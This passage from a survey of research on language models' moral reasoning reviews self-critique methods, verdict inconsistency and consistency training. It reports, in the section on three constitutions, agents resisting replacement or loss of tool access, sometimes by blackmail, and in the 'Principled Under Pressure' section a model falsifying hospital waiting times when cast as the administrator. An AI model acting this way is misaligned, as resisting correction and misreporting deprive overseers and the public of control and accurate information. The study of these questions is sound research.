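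This may mean that reasoning mostly supplies a new justification for the same answer. But many of the first answers may have been right, and the new justification may be much better. However, a model's label for its own framework is weak evidence of why it reached a verdict. Explicit reasoning also doesn't reliably make verdicts steadier, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026).

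The clearest warning comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model learned from its own assessments of its moral arguments. The training made the model more decisive. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% after. But the training barely changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story. When the same dispute was presented from each party's point of view, it did so 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after.

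Suppose a man complains that his neighbour cut down his hedge, and she complains that he let it block her only window. If a model tells each of them they are right, self-critique may not reveal the fault, because each argument looks reasonable on its own. Giving the model both neighbours' accounts in the same conversation would probably help more than another round of self-critique.

### Learning to follow any principle

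Even if self-critique seldom leads a model to a new moral view, it can make the model better at applying a view that someone gives it. Reflect, a method from January 2026, does this without any training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, have a model draft an answer with a set of principles in its prompt, then score the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If sᵢ is the score for principle i, the model criticises and revises the draft whenever

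min sᵢ < 3.

A draft about the neighbour's wifi might score 5 for politeness but 2 for asking about missing context, and the 2 would trigger a revision. In the revision, the model might ask whose wifi it is, and the user could then explain about the forgotten password. Bell and colleagues found that models are better at noticing when an answer violates a principle than at avoiding the violation. This explains how checking could help even though it adds no facts.

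Its successor, Reflect-Reasoning, trains models to do the checking well. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned five models on examples of critique and revision, most of which a larger model had written. A judge model then rewarded the five models when a revised answer was better than the draft. A model could have exploited this by writing bad drafts, so the judge also penalised any draft worse than the original model's answer. Each prompt came with a random selection from 125 principles, so the models had to learn to apply whatever principles they received.

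Bell and colleagues then tested the models on principles not used in training. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of untrained models given the same principles in their prompts in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons. When the untrained models followed the steps of Reflect, the judge still preferred the trained models' answers 66.8–86.9% of the time. The trained models also did better on medical and financial principles in nearly every comparison, although the training had not covered either field.

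The second set of figures partly reflects how often the models revised. The trained models revised more than 90% of the time, while some of the untrained models usually kept their drafts. When both revised, the trained models won only 55.0–82.9% of comparisons, and for two of the five the lead was within the margin of error. The judge may also have been slightly generous. It preferred the trained model's answer in 91.3% of cases, while most people in a human check preferred it in 85.3%. Still, people and the judge agreed on which method was better, and the trained models kept their advantage when Bell and colleagues counted only their shorter answers.

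All these comparisons tested which answer conformed better to the supplied principles, without assessing whether the principles were good. In the notation for comparing outlooks, a model m′ that follows a set of principles K better than m did is an improvement by the standard of K, so m′ >_j m only if the judge j also approves of K, at least for the cases in question. For example, a civil servant who applies housing guidance intelligently and without favouritism will carry out a cruel policy more effectively than a careless colleague would. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that Reflect takes no position on which principles are correct.

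When given a deliberately harmful constitution, the trained models complied with harmful requests less than half a per cent of the time. That is reassuring, but models without this training had similarly low rates, so the resistance probably came from earlier training. The result therefore doesn't show that learning to follow principles taught the models to recognise bad ones. They might also resist a narrow-minded or unfair principle less than one that openly asked for harm.

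### One procedure, three constitutions

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this directly in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by running the same critique-and-revision procedure with three constitutions. The first described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, one that is honest and just, pursues excellence and has a sense of its own dignity. The second adapted Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" to describe an agent that accepts its role and obeys human authority. The third, which they called generic, contained principles of helpfulness and harmlessness like those in Anthropic's original experiment.

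All three constitutions led to much the same answer when a user asked how to steal his grandfather's wallet. But on a standard set of requests for help with things like weapons, harassment and cybercrime, the virtuous and generic models behaved well, while the subordinate ones were easier to misuse. Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models about 779 statements on topics such as acquiring power, escaping human oversight and standing one's ground. The virtuous models endorsed the most statements that would be dangerous in a very capable system, and the subordinate models endorsed the fewest.

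The pattern also held when larger models acted in simulated workplaces. A virtuous agent was more likely to resist when it learned that the organisation planned to replace it or limit its access to tools, while a subordinate agent was more willing to do something harmful. The resistance score counted both mild acts, such as asking for a decision to be reconsidered, and serious ones, such as blackmail.

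The paper's title overstates its evidence. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that a virtuous system would not necessarily try to harm anyone, and some of the traits they count as risky, such as a wish to be more creative, are attractive in people. Developers can also combine the ideals, as Claude's constitution does with good character and acceptance of human oversight. The experiment did not test this combination.

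The experiment is still very useful as a test of self-critique. The models had the same starting point and went through the same procedure, but ended up with opposite strengths and faults. Someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI would prefer the model trained with the virtuous constitution, while someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would prefer the one trained with the subordinate constitution. The critiques could not settle that disagreement, because each set used its own constitution as the standard.

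### Agents that revise their own values

In these experiments, people wrote the principles and models revised their answers to fit. This leaves out the other half of reflective equilibrium, which is revising the principles themselves. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, November 2026) let AI agents do both. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 worked on improving a program over 15 sessions. Some received a short statement of values based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For example, a statement of openness told the agent to prefer bold changes, while one of conservation favoured proven methods. Other agents received no values, or irrelevant text of similar length.

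On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, agents with fixed openness values scored highest, averaging 571,927 points, and those with fixed conservation values scored lowest, averaging 511,544. When the agents could edit their values after each session, the averages were 557,242 and 536,851, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000.

The figures measure the agents' performance, so they don't show whether the agents' values converged. A cautious programmer and a bold one can write equally good programs while disagreeing about how to work. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the revised statements had come to agree. From a preliminary reading, they report that most statements became highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length.

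Agents that started with conservation improved when they could revise their value statements, but those that started with openness did significantly worse than agents that had to keep their original statement. Both groups moved towards the score of agents with no values, about 550,000. Editing may have weakened the original statement's effect, so that the model returned to its usual behavior, but the study did not test this explanation. When a research agent wrote value statements based on selected AI papers, the statements were often cautious and gave no detectable advantage.

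These values concern how to write software, and the agents had a score for their performance. Moral revision has no such score, as Gauthier's complaint about the sportsman shows. Still, the growing statements are a warning for anyone who hopes that a model will refine its own moral principles. Suppose a tax inspector starts with "treat people alike" and adds a clause after every restaurant she visits. After a year she may have a wiser principle, or she may have forty clauses about restaurants that don't help her inspect a hairdresser. She would have to inspect a different kind of business for anyone to find out which, and Liang and colleagues did not test the revised values on another task.

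## How inconsistent language models' moral verdicts are

A quicker way to check the tax inspector would be to send her back to a restaurant she had already inspected, without telling her, and see whether she reached the same decision. Researchers test whether language models' verdicts are stable in a similar way, but they usually change something about the case or the question each time, and some changes give the model a good reason to answer differently.

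### Kinds of inconsistency

Suppose Omar refuses to lend his brother money for a car and asks a model whether he was wrong. Models usually generate text partly at random, so he could get opposite verdicts by sending the same message twice, with no moral difference to justify the change. This inconsistency is minor if the case is close and the answers reflect that, but more serious if both answers sound certain, since Omar will probably see only one.

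Omar might also word his message differently. The verdict should stay the same if he writes "vehicle" instead of "car". But it may reasonably change if he leaves out that his brother needs the car to get to work, even if Omar thinks he has only shortened the message.

A change in who tells the story is harder to assess. The brother's account may contain facts that Omar's leaves out. Even a neutral third-person account no longer shows that Omar is worried enough to ask. His worry may affect how much blame he deserves, but it has little to do with whether he should have lent the money. A model can therefore be gentler with Omar than with a stranger discussing him, but it should not tell each brother that he was right about the loan. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When it compares answers to first-person and third-person versions of a quarrel, it does not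 count a sympathetic opening as a difference if both answers assign fault for the act in the same way.

The clearest fault is a verdict that depends on which option comes first, or on whether the model explains itself before or after deciding, because the format of the question has nothing to do with Omar or his brother.

Finally, a model may say that nobody has a duty to lend to relatives, and then blame Omar for refusing to lend to one. As in reflective equilibrium, either the principle or the verdict may need revising, and keeping both for a while may be better than revising one too quickly.

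Psychologists have found that many features of a case affect people's moral verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists how close the people involved are to each other, how directly someone acts, how emotionally vivid the case is and how the outcome is framed. Most people think we owe more to a brother than to a stranger, so a model ought to respond to closeness. It is much harder to defend a verdict that changes because someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain.

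### Rewriting real quarrels

In *SaGE*, an early attempt to measure the effect of rewording, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models about 50,000 moral questions, many of them paraphrases of one another. They used a model to state the rule of thumb behind each answer, and scored each of the 11 models higher the more alike its rules were across paraphrases of the same question. The best model scored only 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than the more capable GPT-4. Having a model write the rules adds some variation, so the scores are only a rough guide.

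*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared these 129,156 judgments with each model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

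The models sometimes disagreed with themselves even when the post was unchanged. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three readings for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. For a finer measure, each model judged 200 posts 15 times. The researchers then computed

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of readings that led to verdict k. A model that always agrees with itself scores 0, and one that spreads its verdicts evenly over all five scores 1. If it clears the narrator 12 times and blames him three times, it scores about 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. Rewriting changed the verdict more often on posts with high scores, so the inconsistency was concentrated in cases where the model was already unsure.

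Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8.3% of unchanged posts, so these edits seem to have had little effect of their own. Changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva classed as shifts in viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5.

That second figure is well above the background noise, but the label "viewpoint" is slightly misleading. One of the two rewrites kept the first person and mainly removed the forum's language, so that "AITA", short for "am I the asshole", became "Am I at fault?" This rewrite changed 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, also without the forum's language, changed 27.3%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from removing the forum's language and customs. Being at fault is also different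 from being an asshole. A guest who knocks over a vase may be at fault for the damage without having behaved badly, so a model could correctly answer the two questions differently.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a rewrite can still subtly change how deliberate an act seems, which may matter morally. But good reasons are unlikely to explain most of the changed verdicts. Across all the rewrites, 58% of changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and not blaming them.

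The remaining rewrites added or altered a sentence to make the narrator look better or worse, and they changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine often made her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across the dataset, such self-justification slightly increased the blame that narrators received, which is the opposite of what flattery would produce. The new sentence is weak evidence for changing a verdict about what he did, although a man who sees nothing to apologise for may be a worse listener than one who asks.

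### Formats and explicit reasoning

Changing the instructions had a large effect even when the story stayed the same. On the original posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the developer's instructions, which the model reads first, changed 22.5%. Over a larger set of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, structured formats agreed with one another only 67.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report

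κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Some of these changes may be random, but they happen too often for noise to explain them all. They are also hard to justify, because the position of the instructions has no bearing on who was wrong.

When the models received only the story and could answer freely, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. About a fifth of the answers gave no verdict. Declining to blame someone who hasn't asked for a verdict can be tact rather than inconsistency. The exact figures are also uncertain, because a model sorted the free-form answers into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time. Still, this format is the closest to ordinary use, since few people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel ask it to choose from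 five labels.

Explicit reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Four models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same set of 1,200, compared with roughly 22–28% for ordinary models between structured formats. When a model's reasoning showed signs of checking in every format, it gave the same verdict across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when there was no checking. The models usually checked their answers on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement, so the gap isn't evidence that checking does harm. QwQ-32B was the least stable of the four, and its reasoning often went back and forth with "but wait" without settling on anything.

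Some effects of format may be less common than these results suggest. *ABHBench* (2026) found that the order of the options had no significant effect on most of its models, although it affected o3 and o3-mini in about 9% of scenarios. The models' moral choices were also more stable than their other choices. Larger models may be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* asked two Gemma 4 models which of two arguments was better, using pairs that people had rated almost equally. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed the smaller model's choice 35.1% of the time and the larger model's 16.6% of the time.

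### When the stakes change

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Several were newer than the four models in the main fragility experiment, which were released in 2024 and 2025. The models had to act as agents rather than comment on other people's behaviour. Libert and colleagues wrote each of three scenarios in five ways, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times. In one scenario, the agent works in technical support and can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. The extra cost rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

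This design separates a change that should make no difference from one that may. Let p̄ⱼ be the share of runs in which the agent recommends the plan at price level j, averaged over the five wordings. Then

T = Σ |p̄ⱼ₊₁ − p̄ⱼ| and N = |p̄₅ − p̄₁|

are the total and the net movement in that share. They are equal if the share only falls or only rises as the price increases, and N is smaller if the share changes direction. Most models did well on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which is a sensible response to a relevant fact. GPT-5.4 became less willing up to the fourth level, then more willing again when the plan would cost half the pension.

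The models did much worse when only the wording changed. At one level of one scenario, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. These are each model's worst results, and three scenarios are too few to show how common such gaps are. But a customer meets the agent in one situation with one wording, so a good average would not reassure them much.

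An agent could also be consistent but wrong. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently told customers the details instead of sending them a link. It should have switched to the link once the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online, but it kept giving the details.

### Reasons that follow the user's view

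A user's opinion can also influence a model's moral judgments. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this "moral deliberative sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the deliberative form, the model also changes its reasons, so that the user seems to have a good argument for what they already wanted to do.

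Tennant and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with GPT-5.4-pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conversations, the user said early on that he thought he should, or should not, do something, such as expose unethical practices at the resort where he was staying. He later raised one consideration on each side and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all four models' final advice, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

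GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models shifted their advice towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average (2–6.5% of the scale), though in single cases the shift reached 1.5 points. Language that justified the user's preference was most common right after he stated it. Some responsiveness to the user's wishes is reasonable, since a woman's wish to leave her job is a reason for her to leave. But wanting to keep quiet about the resort's practices doesn't make silence any better for the people they harm.

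The user's view had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude was also the least responsive to new, relevant facts. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, a new reason to act moved its advice by only 0.15 points, so some of its resistance to users' views may reflect a general unresponsiveness to new information.

All four models' advice depended on how the conversation unfolded. In 13–22% of cases, swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the model's recommendation for or against acting. Raising them in separate messages instead of together did so in 10–24%. The models tended to favour whichever consideration came last, but this effect was significant only when the considerations came in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues used settings that limit random variation but did not repeat the experiment with other random seeds, so chance may explain some of the reversals,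 though it would not explain the tendency to favour the later consideration. Talk about the weather had no effect on the advice.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in this research, but they are older than Fable 5.2 and the other leading models of late 2026, which may do better or worse.

### Principles, verdicts and conduct

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models apply a single school of ethics consistently. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts that emphasised duties, three that emphasised outcomes and three that emphasised character. They used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements, then looked for contradictions between answers from the same school.

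One paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from a single scenario, in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. When the prompts were about duties, seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. With only nine pairs, three from each model, one conflict more or less would change the rate by 11 points. Across all the scenarios and schools of ethics, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. The models were small (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B).

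Even 18% may be too high. Some prompts asked about lying to the mother and others about telling her the truth, so the answers sometimes concerned different acts. The translation caused trouble as well. Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues translated these as

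M ↔ B and M ↔ ◯(W ∧ E),

where M means that the choice is morally correct, B that motives and consequences are the basis for it, and ◯(W ∧ E) that one ought to do the weighing and considering. Together the statements imply that B is true exactly when ◯(W ∧ E) is, which equates a fact about the decision with a duty. But this odd result comes from translating "depends on" as "if and only if". Someone could easily believe both of Llama's original sentences.

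There is better evidence that some models act against their own verdicts. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a hospital administrator, Dana, whose job depends on reporting shorter waiting times. Asked what Dana should do, a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, said Dana should report the true average of 38 minutes. But when the prompt cast it as Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Overall, the model acted against its own judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, and did so more often under pressure than in matched versions without pressure.

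Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, but the test detected none in Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-OSS-20B or Tulu 3. Another developer fine-tuned Tulu 3 from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so fine-tuning can affect whether a model's behavior matches its moral verdicts.

This finding is harder to interpret because the models could reason before judging Dana but had to reply at once with a single letter when acting as Dana. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the choices of OLMo and Llama closer to their judgments. But it also made OLMo and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow a written rule when the rule harmed someone who wasn't there, so a smaller gap between principle and action was not always an improvement.

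### How people compare

People's moral judgments are inconsistent too. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found that people in the UK were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. But people can sometimes correct themselves when they get another chance.

In the largest experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of pairs. When they judged the cases again, they reduced the difference in 63% of those inconsistent pairs and removed it completely in 46%. The difference stayed the same in 30% and grew in 7%.

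These figures can't be compared directly with the models' rates, because any difference between two ratings counted as inconsistency. To measure its size, let aᵢ and bᵢ be a person's ratings of the two cases in pair i. The total

Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

over the five pairs can range from 0 to 25. It averaged 5.16 in the first round, or only about one point per pair, and fell to 3.16 in the second. Random changes of mind would not normally reduce the average like this, so many participants were probably trying to treat the cases alike.

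People who judged both cases again side by side fully resolved 52% of their inconsistent pairs, compared with 38% for people who judged them again on separate screens. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent did not clearly help further. People who admitted that they had been inconsistent were more likely to correct the inconsistency, but some didn't, and others corrected theirs without admitting it. The figures don't show whether people moved towards the better of their two verdicts.

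Seeing both verdicts together helped people most, but a language model often can't do this because it answers Omar and his brother in separate conversations. Training would therefore have to teach it to give compatible answers when it sees only one of the cases.

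## How training for coherence changes moral verdicts

During training, a developer can compare the verdicts a model gives Omar and his brother about the loan, and adjust the model's weights until the verdicts match.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, express the general aim as making this quantity as small as possible:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of it, f is whatever should stay the same in the model's response, d measures the distance between the two results, and E is the average over many questions and versions. For example, f could be the probability that the model says Omar was wrong, and d the absolute difference. If the probability is 0.2 when Omar tells the story and 0.7 when his brother does, the pair contributes 0.5, and training pushes that difference towards zero.

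*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency training as a family of methods that differ in what the developer varies, which part of the model has to match across the variations, and how the developer measures mismatch. Deciding what to vary is partly a moral decision, because training a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt mentions the brother's need to get to work would teach it to ignore a reason.

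The formula doesn't favour any verdict. The model can reach zero by blaming Omar in both conversations, clearing him in both, or giving the same intermediate probability in both. Every practical method therefore needs another way to choose the answer, and that largely determines which verdicts change.

### Answering as if the slant were not there

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer neutral multiple-choice questions and explain its reasoning. They then added a slant to each question, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was B, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct and the training did not encourage the model to contradict users. Nobody had to supply correct answers, because the model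 was trained on its own responses to the neutral questions.

Before training, GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. Training reduced this effect to 3 points. The effect was 16 points in a version that had a similar amount of extra training on its own answers to neutral questions, so most of the improvement came from pairing those answers with slanted questions. Training with the slanted questions also reduced the average effect of eight biases it had not covered, from 43% to 27%.

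The training had almost no effect on the model's bias from the order of options, though. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping them reversed its choice 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no added sentence for the model to ignore.

These questions concerned facts and logic, but one result is relevant to moral advice. On one test, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses gave a logically valid argument for the answer the slant favoured, and training cut this to 15.1%. Tennant and colleagues found that models in moral conversations similarly supplied reasons for what the user already wanted to do.

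Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches the model's activations instead of its answers. Let h(s) be the activations at one layer and position when the model reads the slanted prompt, and h₀(c) the original model's activations at the matching position in the clean prompt. Activation consistency training minimises the average of

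‖h(s) − h₀(c)‖²

over layers and positions, using only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. The training uses no answers at all, yet it reduced sycophancy on factual questions about as well as training on answers did.

In Blackburn's input-output picture, training a model to match activations is closer to changing how it takes in a case, while training it on answers is closer to changing its response. When Irpan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on answers, it learned to give the clean answer to the slanted prompt, but its activations for clean and slanted prompts moved further apart. So a model might learn to give Omar and his brother the same verdict without coming to represent their stories in the same way.

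Both methods need a clean prompt, but it is often unclear which account of a quarrel is neutral. If a developer treats Omar's account as clean and his brother's as slanted, the model learns to side with Omar. Irpan and colleagues point out that their methods assume good behaviour on the clean prompt and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their safety experiments, they kept only harmful requests that the model already refused when they were put plainly. A developer can fairly easily tell whether a model has refused to help make a bomb, but to keep only good verdicts about Omar, the developer would first have to decide whether he was wrong.

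### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization works without a clean prompt. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a base model and a list of claims that nobody has marked true or false, and search for the labels that fit together best according to the model. For a set D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − C(D).

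P is the probability the base model gives a label after reading the other claims with their labels. C(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the rest, a property Wen and colleagues call "mutual predictability".

If labels are scored only on how predictable they are, giving every item the same label scores well, because a model that has just read a hundred claims marked "true" will predict "true" for the next one. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, the search almost always gave every item the same label in one of their tasks.

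Nobody can try every combination, since even 1,000 claims allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The search therefore goes as follows:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the permitted combinations for the conflicting claims and keep the best one.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

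The search sometimes accepts a lower score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels, and it can revisit claims, so the random starting labels have little lasting effect. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the final labels so that it gives those verdicts without seeing the other claims. On a test of common misconceptions, a large Llama model that learned from its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92% for one that learned from the correct labels.

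The method's labeling errors are not random. Wen and colleagues also trained models on sets of labels with the same number of errors placed at random, and those models did substantially worse than models trained on the method's labels. The researchers suspect that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's understanding of the task.

### A worked example with four moral claims

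Take these claims:

1. Lying to a patient about her test results is wrong.
2. Lying to a patient about her test results is fine.
3. Reading a flatmate's diary is wrong.
4. Reading a flatmate's diary is fine.

Suppose that exactly one of claims 1 and 2 must be true, and exactly one of claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, α is 1, the logarithms are natural, and all four labels in a row are equally predictable.

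| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| false, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |

Marking everything true makes the labels easiest to predict, but the two contradictions lower the score by more than this raises it. The labelling that condemns both acts scores highest. The labelling that approves of both also contains no contradictions, and scores lower only because this model is less likely to continue a pattern of approving of lying and snooping.

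A base model might instead have learned from people who thought it kind to hide bad news and saw nothing private in a diary. Its probabilities for the first two rows might then be reversed, and the same search would label both acts acceptable, with a score of −0.42. Reversing every label never creates a contradiction under rules like these, so adding a thousand more such pairs would not rule out either set of labels. The choice between them depends on which pattern is more salient, meaning which one the base model picks up more readily from the other labels.

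### Which pattern the model picks up

Human writing contains plenty of moral disapproval, so right and wrong should be fairly salient to a model trained on a lot of it. But another pattern in the same claims may be more salient, or the pattern a developer wants may not be salient at all. For example, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The model had no way to infer the preference, and the method did no better than chance.

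Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied what happens when another pattern in the data is more salient than the intended one. They used public statements that others had labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most of the methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods included a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute and had produced labels about as accurate in earlier work.

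In a moral dataset, the competing pattern might be politeness. A model could condemn a tenant who swears at a cruel landlord and approve of the landlord's courteous eviction letter. If it judged every case by politeness, its labels would predict one another very well.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that searching for coherence can work because the base model has already absorbed human supervision from its training data. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as, in effect, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. The most coherent set need not contain the most popular answer to any single question.

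In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else on chips. So 35% have mustard on burgers and 35% have ketchup on chips, which makes each more popular than mayonnaise on that food. But only 17.5% have both mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer.

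Moral opinions could combine in the same way. Suppose pacifists are a minority on every question about war but agree with one another on all of them, while everyone else is divided in dozens of ways. Training for coherence could then move a model from the most common verdict on each question to the pacifist one. The result would still come from opinions in the training data, but it need not be the average of human opinion that Dogkas expects from language models.

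Qiu and colleagues argue that a coherent but false view, such as a conspiracy theory, would not score well in the search because the base model has read too much that conflicts with it. They add that people came to recognise slavery as immoral by seeing that it was inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights. But a slaveholder could also remove that inconsistency by denying that the rights were universal. By their account, the base model's training data determines which way of removing it scores higher. A model trained on modern books would probably reject slavery, while one trained only on slaveholders' books might not.

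### Results on moral benchmarks

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, January 2026) applied Internal Coherence Maximization to moral claims, using four base models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The 2,024 items came from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. One item is the claim that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. The method's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models, more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models did.

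They also used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sections for different kinds of moral judgment. On commonsense cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning on the labels produced by the search brought modest further gains, and matched fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks. The search itself only produces a list of verdicts, so fine-tuning is the step that could change how a model is disposed to judge.

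The gains on utilitarian items were smaller, from 52% to 60% for the same Llama model and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing outcomes is harder than applying everyday norms. But in one of their examples, the model must judge whether it is more pleasant to play hide-and-seek with a younger brother who giggles whenever he is found or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. A model that gets this wrong may only have misjudged someone's tastes.

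The bias test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether the models affirmed each group's rights. Base models failed in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and the new labels in 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

This test favours a method that rewards predictable labels, because the correct label for a given right is the same for every group. If a model affirms the right for 200 groups, the method strongly pushes it to affirm the right for the other 13. This treats like cases alike, which is morally valuable here. But if the model had started by denying the right to most groups, the same method would have pushed it to deny the right to the rest.

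Some of the failures may not be biases either. Half the statements say that a group has a right, and half say that it should have one. Someone who denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country may be accurately describing their government's policy while deploring it. All the models failed less often on statements that used "should".

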